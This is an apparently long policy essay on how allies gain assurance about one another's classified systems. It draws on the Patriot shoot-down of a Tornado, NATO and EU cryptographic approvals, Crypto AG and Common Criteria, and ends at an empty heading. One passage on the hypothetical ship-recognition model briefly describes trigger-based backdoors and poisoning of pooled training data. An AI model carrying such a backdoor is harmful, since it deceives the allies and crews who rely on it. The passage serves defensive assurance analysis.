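# How allies can gain assurance about one another's classified AI systems without sharing the systems

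## What an ally needs to know about an AI system it cannot inspect

In engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what its makers claim and nothing else that is harmful. An armed force can get assurance about its own equipment by reading the design, running tests and questioning the engineers. Allies often can't do this with one another's equipment. A coalition may depend on a system that one member built and keeps secret, and the other members still have to decide whether to risk lives on it. Artificial intelligence makes this old problem harder because a trained model is easy to copy and change but very hard to interpret.

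The producing nation is the state that built or controls the system and withholds its details. The relying nation is the ally that must depend on the system without full access to it. The evaluator is whoever examines the system, such as a government laboratory or a military test unit, and may belong to either nation or to neither. An evaluator gathers evidence, such as test results and fault records, and summarizes it in a verdict, a short conclusion like "approved", "failed" or a score. Nations can share a verdict much more easily than the evidence behind it, and this difference causes most of the trouble between allies.

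### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air defence missile system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery.

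The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, explains why Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a query and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

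The Tornado did not identify itself because its IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code that might have saved the crew, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its operators could see little of the wider air picture.

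The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired, within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as under ten seconds. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, led the Army's later work on Patriot crews, but mentions the figure only in passing. The British board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure of about a minute looks better founded, though neither would have left time to consult an ally.

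People wrote the rules by which Patriot misidentified the Tornado, so it was not a learned AI system, although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the shoot-down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts a contractor's engineer saying that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. The case is still useful because, as would happen with AI, the lives of one nation's aircrew depended on how another nation's software classified their aircraft. The problem was easier with Patriot, though, because American engineers could have shown an ally its criteria line by line, which nobody can do with a neural network.

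### What Britain could have known beforehand

The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that software was one of several causes. British forces could have found some of the others on their own. The RAF could have discovered the silent IFF failure by testing its equipment, and a planner could have seen from a map that the procedures for returning to base did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or missile range.

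The United States held the rest of the relevant information. US operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic misclassified targets, according to Hawley's 2007 review. Developers never fully fixed the problem in software upgrades, and crew training did not cover the test results. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested that assumption. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had already performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

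British aircrew could have heard the complaints, but they could not have learned by observation how broad the criteria were or how the software had performed in its tests. Only the United States could have told them, and since the warnings had not reached the American crews' own training, it's hard to believe they reached the British. The board's published summary does not mention the earlier tests.

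The US Army cooperated well after the accident, and the board thanked it, but the inquiry still took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* (2007) attributes the delay to a wait for a study of the Tornado's IFF and to difficulty in getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. In another friendly-fire case from the same war, an American attack aircraft hit a British vehicle. That inquiry took a further 20 months to publish, while Britain tried to persuade the United States to declassify its own report. These delays arose between very close allies who had deaths to explain. A relying nation that asks for technical data before anything has gone wrong has a much weaker case.

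### Claims, evidence and verdicts

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which came out of work in the US Defense Department, defines assurance in terms of explicit claims. The top-level claim is that, throughout its life, a system used within its defined scope will do the job it was built for without creating unacceptable risks. Developers must support this claim with an assurance case, a structured argument that ties the claim to evidence ranging from the origins of the training data to security test results. The system is assured once the people with a stake in it have examined and accepted that case.

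Two qualifications in the claim matter a great deal to an ally. Checking for the first, "within its defined scope", would have revealed the problem with Patriot. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq produced nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The second, "throughout its life", means that the claim must continue to hold after the system passes its tests at delivery.

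The framework is a proposal, and it leaves templates and worked examples to later work. It requires that testers, operators and decision-makers be able to see how developers justified each claim and which data they used. Within one department, meeting this requirement is a matter of discipline, but a nation that produces a system can give an ally its claims while withholding the justification and data behind them.

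Patriot's later history shows how little an ally can learn from a verdict alone. After 2003 the Army tested a large software upgrade meant to fix many of the faults the war had exposed. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 still occurred far too often in the trial, yet the request to release the upgrade contained the usual comments that all was well and mostly ignored the problems with crew performance and training. An ally who saw only the release decision would not have known about these problems.

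### A ship-recognition model, and why its owner keeps it secret

Suppose that nation A (the producing nation) has trained a model to recognise ships in radar returns and in images from aircraft and satellites. Its labels ("frigate, hostile" or "tanker, neutral") appear on the coalition's shared map. A captain from nation B (the relying nation) may fire on a vessel that the map marks as hostile without ever having had access to the model.

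The parts of this scenario are plausible. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) cites Japan's plan to put AI that identifies vessels on its maritime patrol aircraft. It also describes a US exercise in which a network detected a simulated enemy ship, used AI to choose the best platform to strike it, and passed the target to a destroyer.

"The model" is really several things, and A has a different reason to classify each.

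| Part | What it is | What A would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | The capability itself: whoever holds the weights can copy and run the model, and look for ways to fool it |
| Code | The software that prepares sensor data, runs the model and sets the score at which a ship counts as hostile | Sensor formats, thresholds and links to other secret systems |
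| Training data | The labelled images from which the model learned | Which ships A has watched, from where and how clearly |
| Test data | Images that A held back to measure the model | The conditions that A did and did not try |
| Known weaknesses | The record of what the model gets wrong | Instructions for evading it |

The data may be the hardest part to share. Allies usually exchange finished intelligence, meaning briefings and reports without the technical detail, but AI systems need raw data in bulk. Lin-Greenberg points out that raw files carry extra information, such as an image's spectral signature, which can expose the capabilities and limits of a state's sensors. Contractors may own some of the data, and the law may forbid its release to a particular government even when officials want to share it. B's captain needs the list of known weaknesses more than anything else in the table,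 but it would also do the most harm if it leaked from B to an enemy.

### Deciding together at machine speed

Lin-Greenberg argues more broadly that AI makes it harder for allies to operate together and to make decisions together. Some members will have military AI and others won't, so the burden will fall unevenly, and those that do will hesitate to share the data their systems need to work with other members' systems. AI also speeds up combat, which leaves allies less time to bargain over decisions. He cites a precedent from the 1970s, when improvements in Warsaw Pact forces cut the time NATO expected to have for deliberation before an attack from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving its commanders more authority to act without waiting for politicians.

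He expects allies to differ in how much they trust AI. He cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of respondents in Japan trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. The survey is weak evidence about commanders, because the public's feelings about AI in general are a poor guide to an officer's confidence in a particular tool, and he leaves what military decision-makers believe to future research. His point about time is stronger, and the Tornado case supports it. If B's captain will have only a minute to decide, B has to determine long before the ship sails whether A's labels are good enough to fire on.

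Lin-Greenberg's remedies are mostly formal agreements, common data standards and cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it. These would help allies pool data but would do less to show B that A's finished model works, which requires testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that testing and evaluation are an important but under-represented part of military AI cooperation.

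### Four questions for the relying nation

B needs to know whether the model works in B's own conditions, whether it contains hidden behaviour, whether the version in the field is the one the evaluator tested, and whether A will tell B when the model changes. A problem in any one of these areas can get people killed, even if the other three are satisfactory.

A model's performance at identifying hostile ships depends heavily on how many harmless ships are nearby. The Defense Science Board gave a ratio for Iraq of about 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. If the ratio of harmless to hostile ships were the same, a model that wrongly marked just one harmless ship in a thousand as hostile would produce four false alarms for every real enemy. The same model would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of friends and enemies. B therefore needs to know what A tested the model on,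 as well as its score. Local knowledge can matter more than either. The Patriot software made no use of the fact that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the 2003 war. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that any aircraft in the air was, almost by definition, American or British.

Hidden behaviour can be deliberate. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present, so a test without the trigger will miss it. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, and if a coalition pools its data, the enemy could do this through the member with the weakest network security. Hidden behaviour can also be accidental. Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. A little over a week after the loss of the Tornado, a battery fired at one of these false tracks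 and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Ding considers this fault relatively unpredictable, unlike most of Patriot's problems with telling friend from foe.

An evaluator's verdict covers only the exact version and set-up examined, called the evaluated configuration. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its communications equipment and one set of IFF codes, so a test of a complete battery, however thorough, would have described a different system. A's ship model could differ from its evaluated configuration because the aircraft has a new camera or the threshold for "hostile" has been lowered. Processors can now sign a statement of which software they have loaded, a technique called attestation. This could let B detect the lower threshold if the threshold is part of that software, but not the new camera.

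Fielded systems also change, sometimes within days. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put their launchers on standby to get a second look before firing, but left the software in automatic mode. Under this arrangement, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired, shooting down the F/A-18. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, 2011). Both changes altered what an ally flying nearby could expect from a Patriot battery, and the first change was for the worse.

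A learned model can change far more than that in a single round of retraining, and its accuracy can drift even without retraining, as conditions come to differ from those in the training data. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want monitoring and repeated testing for as long as a system is in use. The potential harm from an error grows with the number of copies. Small Wars Journal contrasts the failure of a single battery in 2003 with an AI error that would recur at every node running the same model. This slightly overstates the difference, since Patriot's broad criteria were generic and presumably sat in other batteries' computers too, but one retrained model from A could mislabel the same ship on every screen in the coalition at once. B can require notice of updates in its agreement with A, but without some technical check, it would learn of an unannounced update only when the labels started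 to go wrong.

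## How NATO and the EU approve one another's encryption equipment

Allies have relied for decades on encryption machines that one of them designed and the others could not fully inspect. A weak machine endangers everyone whose messages pass through it, and its users won't notice, because their messages still arrive in readable form after an enemy has broken the cipher. NATO and the European Union both have specialists examine each product and then send the verdict to members. The two organizations differ in who the specialists are and in how easily a member with doubts can see the evidence.

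### The KG-84 memorandum

In October 1981 the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, approved the KG-84, an American device for encrypting telegraph and data links. It announced the decision in a two-page memorandum, *Communications Security Equipment* (1981), sent to the defence authorities of fourteen nations, NATO's three major commanders and several communications agencies.

The memorandum has four numbered paragraphs, none longer than two sentences. It describes the KG-84 and its range of speeds, and notes that the United States had asked for approval to use it for NATO information of all classifications. The committee then reports that its Communications Security and Evaluation Agency (SECAN) had evaluated the device and found that it "meets all NATO security criteria". The last paragraph grants the approval.

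An ally learned nothing from this about the cipher, the tests or the criteria. The criteria matter because equipment called "secure" may protect messages for only a few weeks. Crypto Museum's *TROL*, a page by an online museum of cipher equipment, cites a 1961 Dutch report for the definition of "high-grade security" used by SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. A machine qualified if it could resist the most capable codebreakers for 45 to 60 days. NATO may well have had a stricter standard by 1981, but an ally that knew only the verdict could not tell how long its messages would stay secret.

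NATO had worked this way since at least 1954, when its *Approval of Electronic Mixer ETCRRM and SECAN Memorandum No. 2* (1954) cleared a Norwegian machine for messages of every classification. Some approvals came with conditions. NATO's *ALVIS, UK Communications Security Equipment* (1962) cleared a British machine called Alvis, provided that users fitted a relay unit to the signal line and kept a secure zone of 50 feet. Two years later, a one-page correction changed the 50 feet to 200, without giving a reason. Electrical cipher machines can leak signals that a nearby listener can pick up, so perhaps someone had found that Alvis leaked further than the first evaluation suggested. If so, users who had followed the original conditions had been exposed for up to two years.

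### SECAN's home in Washington

The KG-84 memorandum gives SECAN's address as Washington, D.C., where the agency had been since at least 1953. In a draft from that year, later released by the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, NSA (1953), NATO invited members to apply to SECAN for help securing their national ciphers, both civil and military. A few months earlier, British and American officials had met in Washington to discuss improving the other members' communications security. Their report, which the NSA also released, went to the two countries' signals intelligence boards for approval, so the bodies that decided how to help allies protect their messages were also involved in intercepting messages.

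SECAN is in Washington, but its staffing is less well documented than its location. A French history of Myosotis, a cipher machine that France submitted to NATO in the early 1960s, reports that American engineers at SECAN carried out all the tests and that no French expert could attend. Crypto Museum repeats this account but warns that the history contains errors, including a claim that another French machine never entered the competition. Its authors also had a grievance, since Myosotis lost. Still, the error about the entrants doesn't mean the history is wrong about who ran the tests, and an American staff would fit SECAN's location.

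When the product was American, as the KG-84 was, an agency in Washington evaluated it at the US government's request. If Americans still ran the tests in 1981, the allies received little more than the producing nation's opinion of its own equipment, issued in NATO's name. They had one good reason to believe that opinion, because American secrets also travelled over NATO circuits and a machine that the Soviet Union could break would have hurt the United States too. That shared interest did not protect the allies against a weakness that only the Americans could exploit.

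When one country evaluated another's encryption equipment, the producing country had to reveal its design. The French cipher machine Myosotis was approved for NATO messages at the highest level, but NATO bought other machines, and France left the alliance's military command in 1966. By then, according to Crypto Museum, the Americans had full details of the machine's cipher logic. France went on to use Myosotis in all its armed forces and its foreign ministry.

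NATO now publishes a catalogue of security products, and NATO's *Vendor Information* sets out the conditions for entry. Ordinary commercial products can qualify with certificates under an international scheme called Common Criteria. A cryptographic product qualifies only if a member nation developed and produced it and that nation's communications security authority evaluated and approved it. The conditions don't require a second nation to evaluate the product, although the technical directives behind them may.

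### The dispute over Alvis

In the early 1960s NATO set out to replace its teleprinter cipher machines with electronic ones, which it called TROL, for tapeless, rotorless and on-line. An Evaluation Group compared the machines that members submitted. It gave the best one 100 points and scored the others against it on technical, operational and logistical grounds. France and the Netherlands, which had both submitted machines, disagreed with the majority and supplied their own scores, which the Military Committee forwarded in its report, NATO (1965). By 1967 only Germany, Britain and the Netherlands were still competing for the main contract, and they agreed on a final set of ratings.

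| Machine | Producing nation | Majority, 1965 | France, 1965 | Netherlands, 1965 | Agreed, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elcrotel | Germany | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Alvis | Britain | 60 | 90 | 80 | 65 |
| Ecolex V | Netherlands | 35 | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| Myosotis | France | 35 | 90 | 55 | no longer competing |

The Dutch gave their own machine twice the majority's score, and the French gave theirs more than two and a half times the majority's score. France also complained that the group's only members were the military commands and nations that had proposed machines. Everyone agreed that Elcrotel was the best, which suggests that the evaluation had some validity. But the other machines' scores look more precise than they were, and the final ones were negotiated. NATO planned to adjust each machine's price by its rating, so a cheap second-best machine could beat Elcrotel.

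A separate security approval dealt with the strength of a cipher, which none of these ratings measured. In January 1967, NATO communications officers drafted a reply to a Dutch proposal to upgrade the alliance's older machines with Dutch add-on units. In the draft, which appears in NATO's *Selection of TROL Equipment* (1967), they pointed out that the security approval of Ecolex V did not cover whether the system suited NATO's operations. The approval also applied only to the configuration NATO had evaluated, in which Ecolex V worked with one particular older machine.

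That summer the Germans and the Dutch raised a similar objection to Alvis. Britain offered Alvis with a separate synchronizing unit, called Vendor, for duplex circuits, which carry messages both ways at once. For simplex circuits, which carry messages one way at a time, it offered Alvis alone. Crypto Museum's *BID/610 ALVIS* explains that the machine needed a synchronizer to provide traffic flow security, which hides from an eavesdropper when messages are passing. NATO was planning on roughly 800 duplex and 750 simplex sets, so almost half would have had no Vendor.

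The two governments had serious doubts about the simplex arrangement and questioned whether anyone had evaluated it. NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, circulated SHAPE's answer in NATO's *Selection of TROL Cryptographic Equipment* (1967). SHAPE confirmed that the Evaluation Group had evaluated both arrangements, and its own experience with Alvis had revealed no "unacceptable deficiencies". But it had heard that the German defence ministry was alleging serious faults, so it put off a final reply until it knew more. Brosio, who was less patient, could not understand how a German paper could alter the group's findings, and he called Alvis "a fully acceptable second best".

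The 1965 report gives the doubters some support, because it contains a score for "Alvis with Vendor" but none for Alvis alone. The group may have tested both, as SHAPE maintained, but an ally with only the table of results could not have known whether the verdict covered half of the planned purchase.

The German paper changed SHAPE's mind, and by late July SHAPE wanted an unbiased investigation by experts from a security agency such as SECAN. The British felt strongly that Alvis had already passed and needed no further tests. In NATO's *Selection of TROL Cryptographic Equipment (Point-to-Point)* (1967), Brosio proposed that SHAPE test Alvis with technical help from SECAN, while NATO's International Staff observed, and report by the end of October. His proposal reserved no places for German, Dutch or British observers. As a concession to Britain, it provided that if Alvis passed, NATO would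 make its choice immediately and consider no more tests of any competing machine.

By 2 October SHAPE had found Alvis unsuitable for simplex circuits unless it was used with Vendor. Roberts (1967), writing as acting secretary general in *Selection of TROL Cryptographic Equipment (Point-to-Point)*, reported that Britain had reservations about the finding but accepted it to avoid further delay, and was now offering Alvis with Vendor for both kinds of circuit. A group of national experts examined this new configuration and recommended tests of the actual switching unit that Britain meant to use (NATO, 1968). Brosio (1968), in *Procurement of TROL Cryptographic Equipment*, told the allies that the tests, held over two days in February, had revealed no basic difficulties, though a separate study had found that the change would increase installation and line rental costs.

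NATO eventually bought Alvis. Crypto Museum calls this "most likely a political decision", but a low enough price could have produced the same result under the agreed formula.

The correction came from Germany and the Netherlands, which had their own machines in the contest. They had engineers who understood this kind of equipment and a commercial reason to look for faults in a competitor's machine. Countries without a machine in the contest, such as Greece and Portugal, had much less reason to look. If an ally relies on nation A's ship-recognition model, there may be no competitor to check it, particularly if A is the only member with a model of that kind.

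### The EU's second evaluator

The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process* (2026) sets out the EU's rules for approving cryptographic products that protect EU classified information. The Council, in which the member governments meet, approved the policy on 27 April 2026. The EU does not leave the second review of a product to rivals.

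The producing nation's crypto approval authority first evaluates the product and approves it. A qualified authority from another member state then examines the product afresh in a second-party evaluation. A separate guideline sets out what this evaluation involves. If the product passes, the second evaluator sends a letter of recommendation and its full report to the Council's General Secretariat, which checks that they are complete and consistent.

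The secretariat forwards only the letter to the other member states. Their information-assurance experts have two weeks to respond in writing, during which the evaluation report and the product's operating instructions are available on request. The letter then goes to the full Council Security Committee for another two weeks, and finally to the member states' ambassadors and the Council for formal approval.

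A member with doubts can ask for more time or submit comments that give specific reasons and describe what would resolve the matter. The secretariat tries to mediate, and if it fails, the committee discusses the problem at its next meeting. It would be hard to give specific reasons without reading the report, and two weeks is not long for a small authority to obtain and study a technical document. The system therefore works best for members that request the report early and have someone who can understand it. Even so, it gives a relying nation a recognized way to obtain the evidence, which the KG-84 memorandum did not.

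The public list gives each ordinary product's manufacturer, approved versions, producing nation and second evaluator. Products for special purposes, and any that the producing nation wants to keep secret, go on a separate, classified list. These products still need a second-party evaluation, and members can still ask for the report.

The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2025) has 55 entries. Authorities from just five countries (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden) carried out all the second evaluations, so the other 22 members depended entirely on their work. Fifteen products are cleared for information up to the level of EU Secret, and in ten of those cases the German and Dutch authorities had checked each other's products. Frequent partners may learn to examine each other's work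 efficiently, but they may also become reluctant to fail it. The second evaluator can also come from the manufacturer's own country. Three entries are for a mobile phone encryption system made by a Swedish company, which Spain evaluated first and Sweden second. The 2026 policy allows this because it defines the producing state as the one that conducts the first evaluation.

### Updates, warnings and withdrawal

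An approval covers named versions, though members differ in how narrowly they specify them. The Dutch secure phone Tiger/R has separate entries for versions 4.1.5, 4.1.6, 4.1.7 and 4.1.8, each with France as second evaluator. A German program for encrypting email has a single entry for "Version 3.X". Users can see much more precisely from the Dutch entries what the evaluators examined, but approving those four versions took more than three and a half years. If nation A retrained its ship model every month, a second evaluator working at that pace could not keep up.

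The 2026 policy also requires the producing nation to give each listed product one of three labels. "Stable" means that it knows of no problem likely to endanger the approval at the next review. "Under consideration" means that the approval still holds but depends on conditions, or that the authority has found problems that could affect the review. "To be retired" means that the approval has a fixed end date. The listing also shows when the producing nation last evaluated the product and when it plans to do so again. These labels are forecasts by the nation that knows the product best. They disclose very little about how the product works, so an AI producer could probably supply similar labels without giving away its model.

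The producing nation almost entirely controls the withdrawal of a product's approval. If the product is becoming obsolete, the nation should say so well in advance. A product labelled stable normally keeps its approval at least until its next scheduled evaluation. If no evaluation is scheduled, users get three years' notice for the stronger products and one year for the rest. If there is an urgent security problem, the producing nation alone assesses the risk. It must promptly notify the secretariat and all known users and describe any workarounds, but it may leave out the reason for the withdrawal. The Council can change an approval without a request from the producing nation, but only in exceptional cases and after consulting that nation. Allies therefore get an independent opinion before they start using a product, but afterwards depend mostly on the producing nation to warn them of problems.

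Members that can't wait for the full process can apply for an interim approval, which normally lasts no more than 12 months. Products that have had no second evaluation are eligible, as are products from outside the EU. The applicant has to explain why no approved product meets its needs and how it will reduce the risk. Interim approvals appear on neither list, but the secretariat reports on them to the member states each year.

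### What happened to the British products

Brexit ended the EU's approval of British encryption products in which nobody had reported a fault. The Council of the European Union's June 2020 list of approved products included seven made in Britain. Second evaluators from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had recommended approving them. In a note at the front of the list, the Council warned that products made in the UK by a British company would lose their approval when the Brexit transition period ended. All seven were gone from the April 2021 list. A few were old enough that they might have been retired anyway, but the note gives Brexit as the reason and mentions no technical problem.

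The Council treated British evaluations more leniently. The 2021 list still has nine products from other countries for which Britain had been the second evaluator, though these were gone by January 2025. This is probably because an evaluation is already complete, while a product needs support for years. Once outside the EU, Britain would have had no duty under EU rules to warn users of a new fault. That concern is reasonable, but it means that a relying nation can lose an approved system for political reasons, at a time unrelated to how well the system works.

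### Crypto AG

NATO's and the EU's procedures both work best when the producing nation wants its allies to have sound equipment. The owners of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, wanted some customers to have weak equipment. In February 2020, German, American and Swiss journalists revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company. The journalists worked from the two agencies' internal documents, with help from historians, according to Crypto Museum. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) traces the company's ties to intelligence agencies, which began before the 1970 purchase, to the friendship between its founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American cryptologist William Friedman.

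The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020) recounts how the United States and its allies used the operation to take other nations' money and steal their secrets. Reported targets included the NATO members Greece, Italy and Turkey, as well as Spain, which joined in 1982. These names come from press accounts of the agencies' documents, which are weaker evidence of what each country bought and which messages it sent over the machines.

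A second evaluation might have exposed the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. In 1961 the Dutch cipher authority examined three electronic designs, from a state laboratory, a university group and the company Philips, and rejected them because all three generated keys by a linear method that codebreakers could attack. The designers were capable but had not known of the problem. Those were honest mistakes, however, whereas the people who weakened Crypto AG's machines had every reason to choose flaws that a customer's experts would miss. Evaluators can also miss honest mistakes. NATO considered the French machine Ulysse, among others, acceptable in 1965, but it later turned out to be cryptographically weak, according to the same French history that is wrong about other details of the contest.

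The choice of evaluator would have mattered even more. A German authority might have been under pressure to pass a machine from a company that German intelligence owned, and an evaluator in Washington would have had the same conflict of interest. SECAN's approval could not have reassured an ally worried about the Americans, though nothing here shows that SECAN ever passed a weakened machine. The EU's rule would have helped only if the second evaluator came from a country that was not in on the secret, had the complete design and knew more about ciphers than the buyer did. The evaluator would also have needed to check that customers received the same machine it had examined, since a dishonest maker can submit a sound version and ship a weak one.

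Crypto AG's customers could have avoided some of this risk by refusing to buy from a company that no ally had vouched for. Under today's rules, a Swiss machine could not enter NATO's catalogue, and in the EU it could get only an interim approval. But those rules apply only to NATO's and the EU's own secrets, so a government buying equipment for its embassies can choose any supplier.

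## Common Criteria certificates and their recognition abroad

Governments use many more kinds of firewalls, smart cards and disk-encryption programs than of cipher machines, and few have enough experts to examine them all. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of such products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a country accepts another's certificates without repeating the evaluation. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

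Recognizing certificates abroad saves work. *One Year of EUCC*, a post by atsec, which runs evaluation laboratories, reports more than 238 evaluations completed under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. Fifty-two of the products later appeared on the US government's list of approved products.

### From security target to certificate

An evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the manufacturer describes the product and states which threats it should withstand and which security functions it has. The manufacturer can write these claims from scratch or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for a category of products, such as passport chips or payment terminals.

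Even a thorough evaluation is of little use to a buyer if the security claims it tests are weak. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate at level 4 of the standard's seven, the highest that the arrangement then covered. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) that the protection profile behind the certificate assumed a "non-hostile" community of users. The certificate may have been accurate, but that assumption does not hold for a computer connected to the internet.

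The manufacturer hires a licensed laboratory, usually a commercial one. The laboratory's evaluators read the design documents, test the product and try to break into it, then write an evaluation technical report. A certification body, traditionally a government agency, monitors the work, checks that the conclusions follow from the evidence, and issues the certificate with a public report. Because the manufacturer pays, a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. The main safeguard against lenient evaluations is the certification body, which can reject a laboratory's findings.

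The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, indicate how closely the laboratory examined the product. At EAL 2, the laboratory works from a description of the product's functions and an outline of its design. From EAL 4, the manufacturer must also show the laboratory its source code, and at EAL 7 it must describe the design in formal mathematics. Common Criteria India, the Indian government's scheme, warns that a higher level means more extensive checking of the claims, not necessarily better security. A separate five-step scale, AVA_VAN, indicates how capable an attacker the evaluators imitated.

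### What the laboratory and the foreign buyer see

The EU's current rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), require the manufacturer to give the laboratory everything it needs for the evaluation, including source code where necessary, with safeguards against leaks. The manufacturer must also keep the records and a specimen of the product for at least five years after any withdrawal of the certificate.

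A foreign buyer sees the certificate, the certification report and the security target. ENISA's *Documents*, a page on the EU cybersecurity agency's website, lists all three for a certificate from April 2026. These can identify a product very precisely and give allies far more information than NATO's memorandum on the KG-84 did. *EUCC Certificates* (2025), the register of the private certification body TrustCB, has an entry for a secure chip that names the manufacturer (NXP), the laboratory and five exact versions of the software. The entry also gives the level as EAL 4 with the hardest grade of attack testing.

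The buyer does not see the evaluation technical report, so it can't tell which attacks the laboratory tried or how close any of them came to working. A foreign government is in much the same position. Participants in the arrangement should share information about how their schemes operate, but they need a manufacturer's written consent to pass on its secrets. The buyer also has to trust that the product it receives matches the one the laboratory tested. EU rules require manufacturers to promise that the two are "strictly identical".

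### The terms of recognition

The May 2000 arrangement covered certificates from EAL 1 to EAL 4 (Common Criteria, 2000). A narrower arrangement replaced it in 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity authority BSI, explains that recognition now normally stops at EAL 2, except for products that conform to a collaborative protection profile. Governments, laboratories and manufacturers write these profiles together and can include requirements from levels up to EAL 4.

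The participants had explained in a 2012 vision statement that they wanted evaluations to produce comparable and reproducible results at a reasonable cost. Under the old terms, two laboratories could examine similar firewalls at EAL 4, each against its own customer's claims, and a foreign buyer could not easily tell from the certificates which firewall was safer. A collaborative profile sets the claims and the tests in advance, so a laboratory in Sweden and one in Canada should do the same work. However, evaluations recognised under the new terms are less thorough. An ally that accepts an ordinary EAL 2 certificate relies on an evaluation that did not require anyone to read the code.

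The 2014 arrangement kept the older one's checks on certification bodies. A new body must go through shadow certification, in which experts from existing participants follow it through real evaluations. All the participants must then consent to its admission, and other participants reassess it at least every five years. These checks let nations that can't examine a product examine its evaluator instead. An ally could ask to watch nation A's test centre evaluate a less sensitive model, and would learn something about the centre's competence without seeing the secret model's weights. But a visit every five years is more likely to reveal poor procedures than to catch a single poor evaluation.

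The participants accept that the arrangement is not legally binding and that they will not try to enforce it in court. A certificate is not an endorsement, warranty or guarantee of the product, either by the body that issued it or by a country that recognises it. If a certified product fails and secrets leak, the relying nation has no claim under the arrangement against the foreign certifier. Its main remedy, if talks fail, is to stop recognising the disputed certificates.

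Many participants lack the means to check a certificate. Only 18 national schemes were issuing certificates in March 2023, and the countries that have joined since then accept certificates without issuing them. Britain, a participant since 2000, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant compared with good design, awareness of threats and a fast response to them. It also cited limited demand from British buyers and developers, so the decision is weak evidence that evaluations don't work. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates, but it has no scheme against which they can compare theirs.

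### The exception for classified information

Article 3 of the arrangement allows a participant to refuse a certificate if it is considering using the product to protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a government could accept a foreign firewall for its tax office and reject the same one for its defence ministry, without having to show that anything is wrong with it. The European agreement published by SOG-IS (1999), a group of senior information security officials, contained the same exception.

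The participants had good reasons for this. The group includes Qatar, Ethiopia and Bangladesh as well as the United States, and few defence ministries would let such varied countries decide what protects their war plans. Spies who want those plans will also try harder than the attackers simulated in an EAL 2 evaluation. Under the 2000 arrangement, governments were expected to deal with sensitive systems through separate agreements, as NATO and the EU do for encryption equipment.

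Nation A's ship-recognition model would handle classified data on a classified network, so Article 3 would very probably apply, and nation B would be free to ignore A's certificate. The arrangement has never required allies to honour one another's certificates for secret military systems, so its long record is little evidence of whether they would.

### Deeper recognition in Europe

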